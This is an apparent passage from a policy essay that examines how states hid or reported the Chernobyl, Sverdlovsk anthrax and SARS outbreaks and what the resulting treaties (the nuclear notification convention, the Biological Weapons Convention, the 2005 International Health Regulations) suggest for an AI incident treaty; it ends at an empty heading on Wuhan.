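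The control rods could make this worse. Operators lower these rods into a reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. In an RBMK, full insertion took 18 seconds. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part got there. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom briefly sped up. If operators had raised nearly all the rods, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore increase the reactor's power.

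Both problems had appeared earlier. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, is a report by a group of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. In November 1975, an accident at the Leningrad plant's first RBMK reactor destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The following year, a ministry commission called for a faster shutdown system, and Shteynberg's commission inferred that the ministry commission's members had understood that the design was at fault. The people who ran RBMK plants did not learn the real causes, and the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad.

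Engineers discovered the rod problem in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They found it at the same time in Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes but made none, and the plants did not adopt the interim rules he had recommended. According to Shteynberg's commission, the designers never properly warned operating staff what the flaw could do. Apparently many people in the industry believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

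The Leningrad case is the better example of secrecy, while the handling of the control rods looks more like neglect. Both originated in the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, which also built the country's nuclear weapons. Until 1984 the state's nuclear safety supervisors belonged to the same ministry. A participant in the later Soviet reappraisal told Nuclear Engineering International that one leading institution's "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" had bred arrogance. An outside regulator might have asked why nobody had carried out the promised changes. The commission believed that even a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise might have prevented the disaster.

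### The account given in Vienna

In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented their explanation to a large meeting of foreign experts in Vienna. Many of those present had expected less candour. The scientists supplied detailed data and acknowledged that steam could speed up the reaction, but they put most of the blame on the operators. The IAEA's advisory group found the explanation plausible and based its first report on it. Six years later INSAG-7 corrected much of it:

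| The 1986 account, based on Soviet evidence | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts of heat | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| Operators broke the rules by blocking the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Operators disabled an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures allowed this, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
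| Operators left too few control rods in the core | True, but they did not understand how dangerous this was, and the control room had no convenient display of the figure |
| No mention of the flaw in the rods | Lowering the rods was probably a decisive factor |

The omission of the rods was almost certainly deliberate. Investigators had reported defects in the design by early June. On 3 July Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry, told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous", and the secrecy list with the "true reasons" at its head was circulating within days. The government therefore knew about the defects when it sent scientists to Vienna a month later, though some of the scientists may not have known everything.

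Foreign analysts found the gap in the Soviet account only because the data released with it were good enough to check. Some of them could not reproduce the power surge from the causes given in Vienna, so they looked for another mechanism and proposed the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

Soviet engineers made repairs despite the secrecy. Within six weeks of the accident they had drawn up measures that included keeping rods partly inserted and adding absorbers to the core. But the secrecy left the operators with more than their share of the blame, and kept the public and foreign experts from knowing how much of the danger lay in the design. INSAG-7 also faults the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot when the reactor was already in a bad state. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy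 chief engineer, disputed parts of the report's technical analysis.

### What the convention requires

In his speech of 14 May, Gorbachev proposed an international system for reporting reactor accidents, and the White House replied that it strongly supported prompt reporting. He then wrote to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, suggesting that states' obligations be put into one or more conventions (Gorbachev, 1986, *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*). It helped that the government most at fault wanted a treaty. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna on 26 September, and it took effect a month later.

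The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Under Article 1, a state has a duty to notify only if three things are true:

- The accident involves a listed type of facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The material has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

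The state must then notify the IAEA and any state that the accident may physically affect. Article 2 requires it to do this "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. The notice must give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must promptly follow with any information it has that would help others limit the consequences, including the known or assumed cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, and monitoring results. The IAEA passes the initial warning on to its members and the other parties.

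The duty to notify is narrow, which is sensible in one respect, because a state need not hand over a reactor design. It must explain the accident's cause only as far as the cause is relevant to the radioactive material crossing the border, and it can supply follow-up details in confidence. The weakness is that the notifying state decides whether the accident could matter to other states. The convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site and sets no penalty for failing to notify. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out of these procedures, as Uzbekistan did in 2025 according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

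Even if the convention had existed in 1957, its border condition might well have exempted the Soviet Union from reporting the Kyshtym accident, because the known fallout lay deep inside the country.

### Why nuclear weapons are missing

The convention has no general exemption for military accidents. Its list of covered facilities and activities begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which is broad enough to include a submarine's reactor. The list also includes fuel-cycle plants, waste stores, and the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste, and it does not distinguish between civilian and military uses.

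The duty to notify covers only accidents involving the facilities and activities listed in Article 1, such as reactors and waste stores, and nuclear weapons are not on the list. The entry on radioisotopes covers only agricultural, industrial, medical and related scientific uses, with a separate entry for power in spacecraft. Weapons accidents therefore fall under Article 3, which says that states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents outside the list. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain and scattered plutonium from its hydrogen bombs. Under the convention, reporting such an accident would be voluntary even if the plutonium landed in another country.

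The five main nuclear powers declared that they intended to report weapons accidents too, a useful political promise that no other state can enforce. Leaving these accidents out of the convention's binding requirements probably allowed states to reach agreement in a single summer, since none of the five would have readily accepted a duty that might reveal where its warheads were. A treaty on AI incidents could likewise leave out military systems, but it would then not cover many of the accidents that governments most want to hide.

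### Did Chernobyl open the way to arms inspections?

Soviet governments had long resisted foreign inspectors, whom they regarded as spies. In September 1986, days before states adopted the notification convention, the Soviet Union accepted an agreement in Stockholm that let other states inspect military activities on its territory and gave it no right to refuse. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further by allowing inspectors at missile bases. Both agreements followed the Chernobyl accident, but the timing alone does not show that the accident led to them.

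There is evidence for a link. Gorbachev told colleagues that one or two more such accidents would be worse than a total nuclear war, and in his letter to Blix he went straight from the reactor to a ban on nuclear tests, "subject to verification, of course". The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *A Failed Empire* (2007), credits the accident with doing much to change how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear danger and secrecy.

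The dates make it unlikely that Chernobyl started the change. On 15 January 1986, three months before the explosion, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons and accepted on-site inspection where necessary. In March he offered President Reagan a summit on a test ban. A press digest held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical library, shows that the Soviet army's newspaper was already discussing how to verify such a ban that month. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista puts more weight on contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, which also predated the accident, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999).

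The accident did not persuade everyone, either. In August 1986 a senior party official called the Soviet pause in nuclear testing a "risky step", and analysts at FBIS (1986), the American service that monitored foreign media, saw signs of unease in the Soviet military. Chernobyl probably strengthened Gorbachev's position in pursuing a policy he had already chosen. Twenty years later he called the accident a "historic turning point", but he was speaking of freedom of expression inside the Soviet Union.

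### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the convention, four of them international organisations. The convention also gave worried governments and journalists somewhere to ask about rumoured accidents. When rumours of another Soviet accident spread through Europe in February 1988, the IAEA could state that it had received no report, although this is reassuring only if states do report accidents.

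In autumn 2017, laboratories in most European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air. No state had announced a release. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals. Other fission products were nearly absent, which counted against a reactor accident, and the chemistry suggested a late stage in the reprocessing of spent fuel. The obvious candidate was Mayak, the plant where the Kyshtym accident had happened sixty years earlier. Russia's weather service had recorded very high ruthenium levels nearby. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that Mayak was responsible and suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite burning up in the atmosphere.

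Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the convention. The concentrations over Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for another state. But a government can't be sure of that in the first hours, and Article 1 also covers releases that "may" have such effects. Although the neighbours turned out not to need a warning to protect their citizens, they still needed an explanation, and the convention gave them no way to compel one.

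The convention was harder to apply to a Russian military accident two years later. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range on the White Sea killed five Rosatom employees and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Western officials suspected a nuclear-powered missile. If it carried a reactor, the words "wherever located" could cover it, but Russia would again have had no duty to report without a significant release across a border. In the following days several Russian stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sharing such data was voluntary.

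## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and the ban on biological weapons

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. At least 66 people died. No foreign instruments detected the spores, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Outsiders argued for more than a decade about whether this was true. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, so the accident might be evidence that the Soviet government was breaking the treaty.

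### What the meat story did to the response

Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. The bacterium forms spores that can survive for years in soil. People usually catch it through the skin from infected animals. Infection from eating infected meat or breathing in spores is rarer but much more often fatal.

The laboratory was on a military base called Compound 19. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The wind carried the spores over a residential district and a ceramics factory, and the first victims fell ill two days later.

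Health officials responded to the epidemic by concentrating suspected cases in one hospital, giving antibiotics to patients' households, and vaccinating about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees. Officials burned uninspected meat at road checkpoints and printed 20,000 copies of a leaflet about anthrax. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) reproduces the leaflet. It mentioned that anthrax could affect the lungs, but all its advice was about animals, meat and milk.

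The false explanation may have led to avoidable deaths. Inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and at least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill after that date, according to the case table in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Antibiotics might have saved some of them. Giving the drugs to a patient's family made sense if the family had shared contaminated meat, but many of the people at risk were the patient's workmates. The vaccinations did cover the right district. It isn't clear how soon the military understood what had happened, but civilian doctors needed to know where the spores had come from and which way the wind had been blowing.

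Local medical officials later said that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats a report that the KGB destroyed most of them. Some KGB records survived, and the Russian government used them in 1992 to list 68 dead whose families were due compensation. The better medical evidence came from Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two pathologists who had done autopsies during the epidemic and kept notes and tissue samples. They published their findings in 1993, and *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) explained to Western readers that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 2016, scientists recovered the pathogen's genome from the samples (Medical Xpress, 2016).

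### An accusation nobody could test

The first public report appeared in October 1979 in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. It gave few details and estimated the deaths in the thousands. American intelligence agencies then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

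On 17 March 1980, while members of the convention were meeting in Geneva for their first review of how it was working, the American ambassador asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry for an explanation. The story was in the press within a day, and a State Department spokesman spoke of "disturbing indications" that Moscow had broken the treaty, according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*. The Soviet reply came on 20 March, the day before the conference ended. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), the ministry said there had been an ordinary outbreak among animals and people had eaten meat sold without veterinary checks. It accused Washington of inventing a pretext to undermine the convention. The American diplomat who received the reply answered that his government had to raise the matter before the conference closed.

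Meselson reported a view that leaks from the White House had ruined any chance of settling the matter quietly. The leaks can't have helped, but the Soviet government told the same story in private for another decade, so a more discreet approach would probably have failed too.

The convention had no inspectors. Article V required members to consult one another about problems, and a member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners and most of the American evidence was classified, so other governments could not check the accusation any better than the denial.

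Even an honest answer about the leak might not have settled whether the laboratory was legal. The convention allows members to keep germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that those purposes justify. Researchers who want to protect soldiers from anthrax and people who design weapons both need to know how many spores cause infection and how a cloud of them behaves. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency called peaceful and military disease research "virtually indistinguishable".

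American analysts therefore tried to infer the laboratory's purpose from the accident. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) argued from the number of people who fell ill that the laboratory must have held more of the agent than peaceful work required. It concluded that there was a "high probability" that the laboratory still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but saw too little evidence that the laboratory was currently producing them.

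The committee also noted that Soviet officials usually announced natural epidemics but had said nothing about this one. This was a reasonable observation, but it made secrecy count as evidence of a forbidden programme. Admitting the leak might not have helped either, because the committee had considered a botched vaccine test or production run as an explanation and rejected it. A government with a legal laboratory could therefore expect to be disbelieved if it admitted such an accident, and to look guiltier if it hid the accident and was found out.

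### Why some Western scientists believed Moscow

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, examined the intelligence for the US government in 1980 and was not convinced. Much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American scientist who had been working in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. The timing was also odd, because experts believed that inhaled anthrax made people ill within about six days, yet people were still falling ill in mid-May. American analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the cloud, so both governments' explanations included contaminated meat.

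Meselson had another reason to distrust the agencies. The Reagan administration had accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and he took part in investigations that helped show the charge was unfounded.

In April 1988, after Matthew Meselson had spent years asking for information, three senior Soviet physicians presented their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They blamed the outbreak on a 29-ton batch of badly sterilised bone meal, which farmers had fed to their animals. They showed photographs of damaged intestines and counted 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths among the intestinal patients. Nearly a third of the intestinal cases, they said, were workers at the ceramics factory, where infected meat had gone on sale on 8 April. They said almost no children fell ill because families saved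 scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest work.

Meselson found the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and called for a review of the American version. The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The CIA had titled its analysis of the 1988 presentations "The Deception Continues", and it was right that the Soviet account was a deception.

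The Soviet account was persuasive partly because much of it was true. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax south of the city, the region had a long history of the disease, and there was a cluster of cases at the factory. The visitors did not supply the tissue from between the lungs that would have shown that the victims inhaled the anthrax, or a map of where the victims had been. Meselson kept asking to go to Sverdlovsk, and he and the colleagues who had attended the meetings thought the account needed more evidence. But he gave the Soviet government more benefit of the doubt than it deserved while it was withholding the decisive records.

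### Finding the source from wind and working hours

Russian journalists reopened the question in 1990. In February 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological warfare installation. In May he said publicly that the KGB had "admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon expressed doubt, so the matter remained unsettled even in Moscow.

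Meselson's team went to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The researchers did not have the hospital records, so they combined the compensation list with gravestones, the pathologists' notes, several hospital lists and the case histories of five survivors. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives, mainly to find out where each patient had been before falling ill. The team's work produced data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

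The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors. It mapped day workers at their workplaces, and mapped pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at their homes. Fifty-seven of the 66 fell inside a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it.

Five army reservists among the patients helped to date the leak. They lived and worked outside the affected part of the city but had attended daytime classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, as one diary confirmed. Archived weather records from the airport showed that the wind blew along the strip from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. that day. It did not do so again before people began to fall ill, and it seldom did during the rest of the month. Six villages where animals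 had died of anthrax lay along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away.

Meat from scattered private sellers was very unlikely to have produced this pattern. The dates also explained the late deaths. If everyone had inhaled the spores on 2 April, the most common delay before illness was nine or ten days, and the longest among those who died was 43. Experiments on monkeys had already found delays that long, so the supposed six-day limit for people, which was based on very little data, was wrong.

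The amount released, which was the basis of the original American accusation, is still in dispute. The team estimated it from the death rate in the ceramics factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometres downwind, which was about 2 per cent of the workers. On one set of assumptions, taken from a large experiment on monkeys and a Pentagon estimate for humans, inhaling nine spores would kill 2 per cent of people. A standard model of how a plume spreads in the wind implied that each worker breathed in roughly two of every billion spores released. If each worker inhaled nine, then about 4 billion spores were released, weighing a few milligrams. Another estimate, which used experiments on less sensitive monkeys and assumed that everyone is equally vulnerable, was 150 times higher, or nearly a gram.

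The Defense Intelligence Agency had put the release at up to ten kilograms, at least 10,000 times what Meselson's team estimated. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. The team's method is easier to check, though its two estimates are far apart. But the size of a leak is poor evidence of the size of the plant, since a factory could make anthrax by the ton and lose a gram through a vent. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, described production at Compound 19 as industrial. The American analysts were probably right about the programme, even if they badly overestimated the release.

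The death toll is also in some doubt. *The sepsis model*, a medical review, cites an estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths. Meselson's team thought its list might include most or all of the dead, and 61 of the names matched gravestones in the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims.

The researchers did all this without interviewing anyone in Compound 19. Outsiders can find the source of an outbreak without entering the suspect building if they can visit the city and talk to the families. But the researchers could not find out what the laboratory had been doing.

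### Three governments inspect one another

Soviet leaders had another chance to admit the truth before Yeltsin did. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain and described a huge secret programme. Two months later Soviet officials discussed Sverdlovsk and decided to keep the cover story. The Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation. According to internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that exchanging information would contradict all the previous claims that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down. By then officials were hiding the accident to protect their earlier denials as well as the programme.

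The British and American governments protested privately in May 1990, and their experts visited four Soviet institutes the following January. The British weapons inspector David Kelly described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. A Soviet team toured American sites in December 1991, saw the derelict remains of the weapons programme the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that the Americans were keeping it in reserve.

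In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States made a more formal agreement that let each visit non-military biological sites in the others' territory, as long as commercial secrets were protected. Working groups would prepare further steps. British and American experts visited four Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At three of them they found signs of a weapons programme after 1975, when the convention took effect, including large production lines in hardened buildings and chambers for testing germ clouds. The Russians visited three American sites and a British firm that had packaged anthrax vaccine.

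The arrangement then collapsed, mainly because Russia would not open its military laboratories. Compound 19 was one of these, so the inspectors never reached the place where the leak had happened. The two sides also argued about where one site ended and the next began, which mattered because each batch of visits covered only four sites. The American drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that the Russians got in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the episode had alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry.

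The inspections made the British and Americans more suspicious. Their inspectors had detailed information from a defector and could recognise a false explanation, but no neutral body existed to rule on what they saw. In November 1992 a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute and concluded that nothing improper was happening there, but the British and American observers thought the inquiry was superficial.

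### The protocol of 2001 and the American projects

From 1995, about 55 governments negotiated a protocol, a binding addition to the convention that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. They had a compromise text by July 2001. Speakers representing more than 50 of those governments supported it as the basis for a final deal, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002).

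On 25 July the United States rejected the text and said that no changes could save it. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives Ambassador Donald Mahley's reasons. He argued that chemical weapons need a limited number of recognisable factories, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites. Inspectors would see only a few of these facilities, chosen nearly at random and mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. They might also learn American commercial secrets, or secrets about defence against germ weapons.

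The visits to Russia partly support Mahley's argument, since inspectors had gone into the most suspicious buildings they knew of and still could not get an honest account. His argument is weaker against investigations of disease outbreaks, which the draft protocol also included. Sverdlovsk is the best evidence that these can work. The United States proposed such investigations that November, but its version covered the site of an outbreak and not suspect facilities, and it left the investigated state in control of the area. It also came with a procedure for settling doubts by "mutual consent", which the Soviet government of 1979 would not have given. The United States also proposed asking countries to report releases that could affect other countries. Like the nuclear convention of 1986, this would not have covered an accident whose victims were all in the country where it happened.

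On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the American government had been running three secret biodefence projects. One team had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed anthrax bomblet, and another had built a mock germ factory. The third project was a plan to reproduce a genetically modified strain of anthrax, allegedly resistant to vaccines, that Russian scientists had made. The Defense Department said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but some experts thought it broke the convention.

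Members of the convention had agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence work. Diplomats told the analyst Jenni Rissanen that the United States had left these projects out (*Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, 2002). The omission made people suspect that Washington knew the work was questionable and had rejected the protocol to avoid scrutiny. American analysts had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet silence in 1980.

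Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian general who denied that Compound 19 had caused the epidemic, had offered the same defence for the same kind of work. He said in a 1998 interview that the compound's workshop had made copies of small American germ bombs because Russia had to learn what an attack would look like. Many Western readers will have doubted this explanation from him but found it easier to believe from the Pentagon. They had some grounds for this, because the Soviet programme was enormous and there is no comparable evidence of an American one after 1969. But a government without access to either country's laboratories had to judge the explanations mostly by its existing loyalties.

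The revelations made it harder for the United States to demand openness from others, but they did not defeat the protocol, which Washington had rejected six weeks earlier. In November John Bolton, a senior State Department official, publicly accused several countries of running secret weapons programmes, and some delegates suspected that he was trying to draw attention away from America's own conduct. The review conference broke down on 7 December, when the American delegation demanded that the negotiating group's mandate be ended less than two hours before the scheduled close.

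### How much of the damage came from the leak

The leak may not explain all of this, but it probably made American officials more sceptical of any treaty that relied on a rival's word. A memo of October 1986, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance*, called the outbreak one of the main incidents that had hindered confidence in Soviet compliance, and the Reagan administration cited it for years.

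But the treaty survived. It had 143 members by March 2000, when Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed it in the Washington File's *Joint Statement on Biological Weapons Convention 25th Anniversary* (2000). NTI, a non-profit group that works on weapons threats, now lists 190. Members also built up the treaty's procedures during the worst of the dispute. According to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), the 1980 conference agreed that experts could meet to consult about a problem, and the next two conferences developed the idea. In 1986 members agreed to exchange declarations about their laboratories. The Soviet Union declared the Sverdlovsk facility the next year, but claimed it held no pathogens.

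Mahley's objections to the protocol concerned biology, business and American secrets, and would have applied even if no anthrax had leaked. Earlier in 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and others had also resisted moving to the compromise text. Kelly notes that the leak itself produced no concerted international response, and that it took Pasechnik's defection to get Western leaders' attention.

The Soviet weapons programme did far more harm to the convention than the accident did. Western suspicion was largely correct, and the cover-up gave the programme more time. According to Yeltsin, the KGB's chairman telephoned the defence minister and ordered the production facilities scrapped, but the laboratories moved to another region and the work continued. A new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. Proof of the leak in 1979 might have exposed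 the programme a decade before Pasechnik did, though without inspections Moscow could still have claimed to be making vaccines.

Russia and the United States have continued to distrust each other. Russia blames the United States for blocking a protocol since 2001, according to Embassy Life. In November 2022 Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary for arms control, told BNN Bloomberg (2022) that Russia could be using unsupported allegations about American germ weapons in Ukraine to hide a programme of its own. The review conference she was attending still set up a working group to strengthen the convention and reopened discussion of verification and legally binding measures, according to Dando and Whitby (2024).

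## SARS as a state secret, and China's present rules on AI incidents

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. For the first three months, doctors and journalists who wrote about it risked punishment for leaking state secrets. Unlike the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, SARS spread from person to person and through air travel, so the outbreak soon became known. It led governments to rewrite the international rules on reporting disease. China required its officials to report faster to their superiors but gave the public no right to be told. Its present rules on software flaws and cyber incidents, which would also cover many AI accidents, take much the same approach.

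### A report that few people could open

The secrecy came from a standing rule, so nobody had to decide to keep SARS secret. According to ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*, the health ministry and the state secrets bureau had in January 1996 classified the "highest level infectious diseases" as highly secret from the first case until the official announcement. Yanzhong Huang, a political scientist writing in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), describes the rule more broadly, as covering any infectious disease that the ministry had not yet announced. SARS was too new to be on any official list, so the rule as ChinaFile describes it may not have applied, but few doctors or journalists would have wanted to test that.

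Officials had to report a disease only if the law on infectious diseases listed it, and provinces had to publicise an epidemic only after the ministry had authorised them to. Local officials therefore had no legal duty to report SARS, and they had a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

Experts from the health ministry reached Guangdong on 20 January 2003 to investigate the outbreak, and a week later a joint team sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret". Only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most staff had already left for the Chinese New Year. Because the report was classified, Guangdong could not discuss the disease with other provinces or warn neighbouring Hong Kong. When a military hospital in Beijing admitted northern China's first patient on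 2 March, its doctors knew almost nothing about the illness.

Secrecy was only part of what went wrong. The report did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious or call for strict precautions, so a wider readership would still have lacked information it needed. Canada had no such secrecy rule and also struggled to control SARS. But with even a poor warning, doctors in Beijing would have known to ask a patient with a strange pneumonia whether he had been in Guangdong.

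Officials also feared panic, with some reason, but rumours had already spread while the government was saying nothing. On 8 February people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began texting one another about a "deadly flu", and local websites mentioned bird flu and anthrax. Two days later the local media acknowledged the disease and advised people to air their rooms, wash their hands and use vinegar fumes. Residents emptied the pharmacies of antibiotics, and some cities ran out of vinegar. On 11 February the province admitted to 305 cases. On 23 February, after some newspapers had questioned the province's handling of the outbreak, its propaganda bureau stopped the coverage again.

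### Jiang Yanyong's letter

By March there was also a political motive for secrecy, because the National People's Congress, China's legislature, was about to meet and install a new government. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, later said that medical staff in the city's military hospitals had been told about the dangers of SARS early that month and instructed not to publicise them in case this disturbed the meeting.

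The secrecy also misled the government. Beijing's city authorities hid the scale of the epidemic from the Communist Party's national leaders. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their SARS figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April a cabinet meeting chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao relied on a ministry briefing and declared SARS "under effective control".

The World Health Organization (WHO) advised travellers that day to stay away from Hong Kong and Guangdong. The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told a press conference that China was safe and put Beijing's total at 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang then e-mailed two television stations to say that the minister was lying. He wrote that a single military hospital had 60 SARS patients and that seven had died. Neither station used the message, but *Time* magazine put the story on its website on 9 April.

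The leadership moved quickly. On 17 April the Politburo's Standing Committee warned officials against covering up cases, and state media began printing daily figures for each province. On 20 April the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts. By the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. Jiang's letter was probably the immediate trigger, but the WHO's travel advice and foreign newspapers had already put pressure on Beijing. One newspaper had urged other countries to suspend all travel links with China.

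*HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19* reports that the WHO eventually counted 8,098 probable cases and 774 deaths in 26 countries. More than 5,300 of the cases and 349 of the deaths were in mainland China. Nobody knows how many of these people would have avoided infection if the Guangdong report had circulated in January.

For a few weeks, the new openness even extended to the armed forces. On 2 May the official news agency reported a submarine accident that had killed 70 people, which the government would normally have kept secret. On 12 May China issued regulations that required officials to report health emergencies truthfully, but, as Huang points out, they did not give the public a corresponding right to be informed. The same day, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread "rumours" about SARS could go to prison for up to five years.

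### The health regulations of 2005

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries deal with disease that may cross borders. In 2003 they required governments to notify the WHO only of cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS. Governments had agreed in 1995 to revise the regulations but had made slow progress. SARS gave them a reason to finish, and the World Health Assembly adopted a new version in May 2005, which took effect two years later.

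The new version replaced the short list with a test. A government must consider four questions about an unusual health event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment. For a few diseases, now including SARS, it must notify the WHO of every case.

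This duty is wider than that in the 1986 nuclear notification treaty, which requires states to report only releases that may cross a border. A state must report an event that is both serious and unusual even if every victim lives in one city, and another article covers unusual events whatever their origin. The Soviet government would have had to report the Sverdlovsk epidemic under these rules.

The regulations also let the WHO act on unofficial reports, such as a newspaper article or a doctor's e-mail. It must ask the government concerned about the report, and the government then has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. This procedure is probably the most useful idea in the regulations for anyone designing a treaty on AI incidents, because it can start without a report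 from the responsible state.

The rules have two large gaps. The 24-hour period for notification begins only when the government finishes its own assessment, so a government that doesn't want to know can delay, though it is supposed to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. The WHO also has no right to enter a country and no power to impose penalties.

### How the regulations worked in Wuhan

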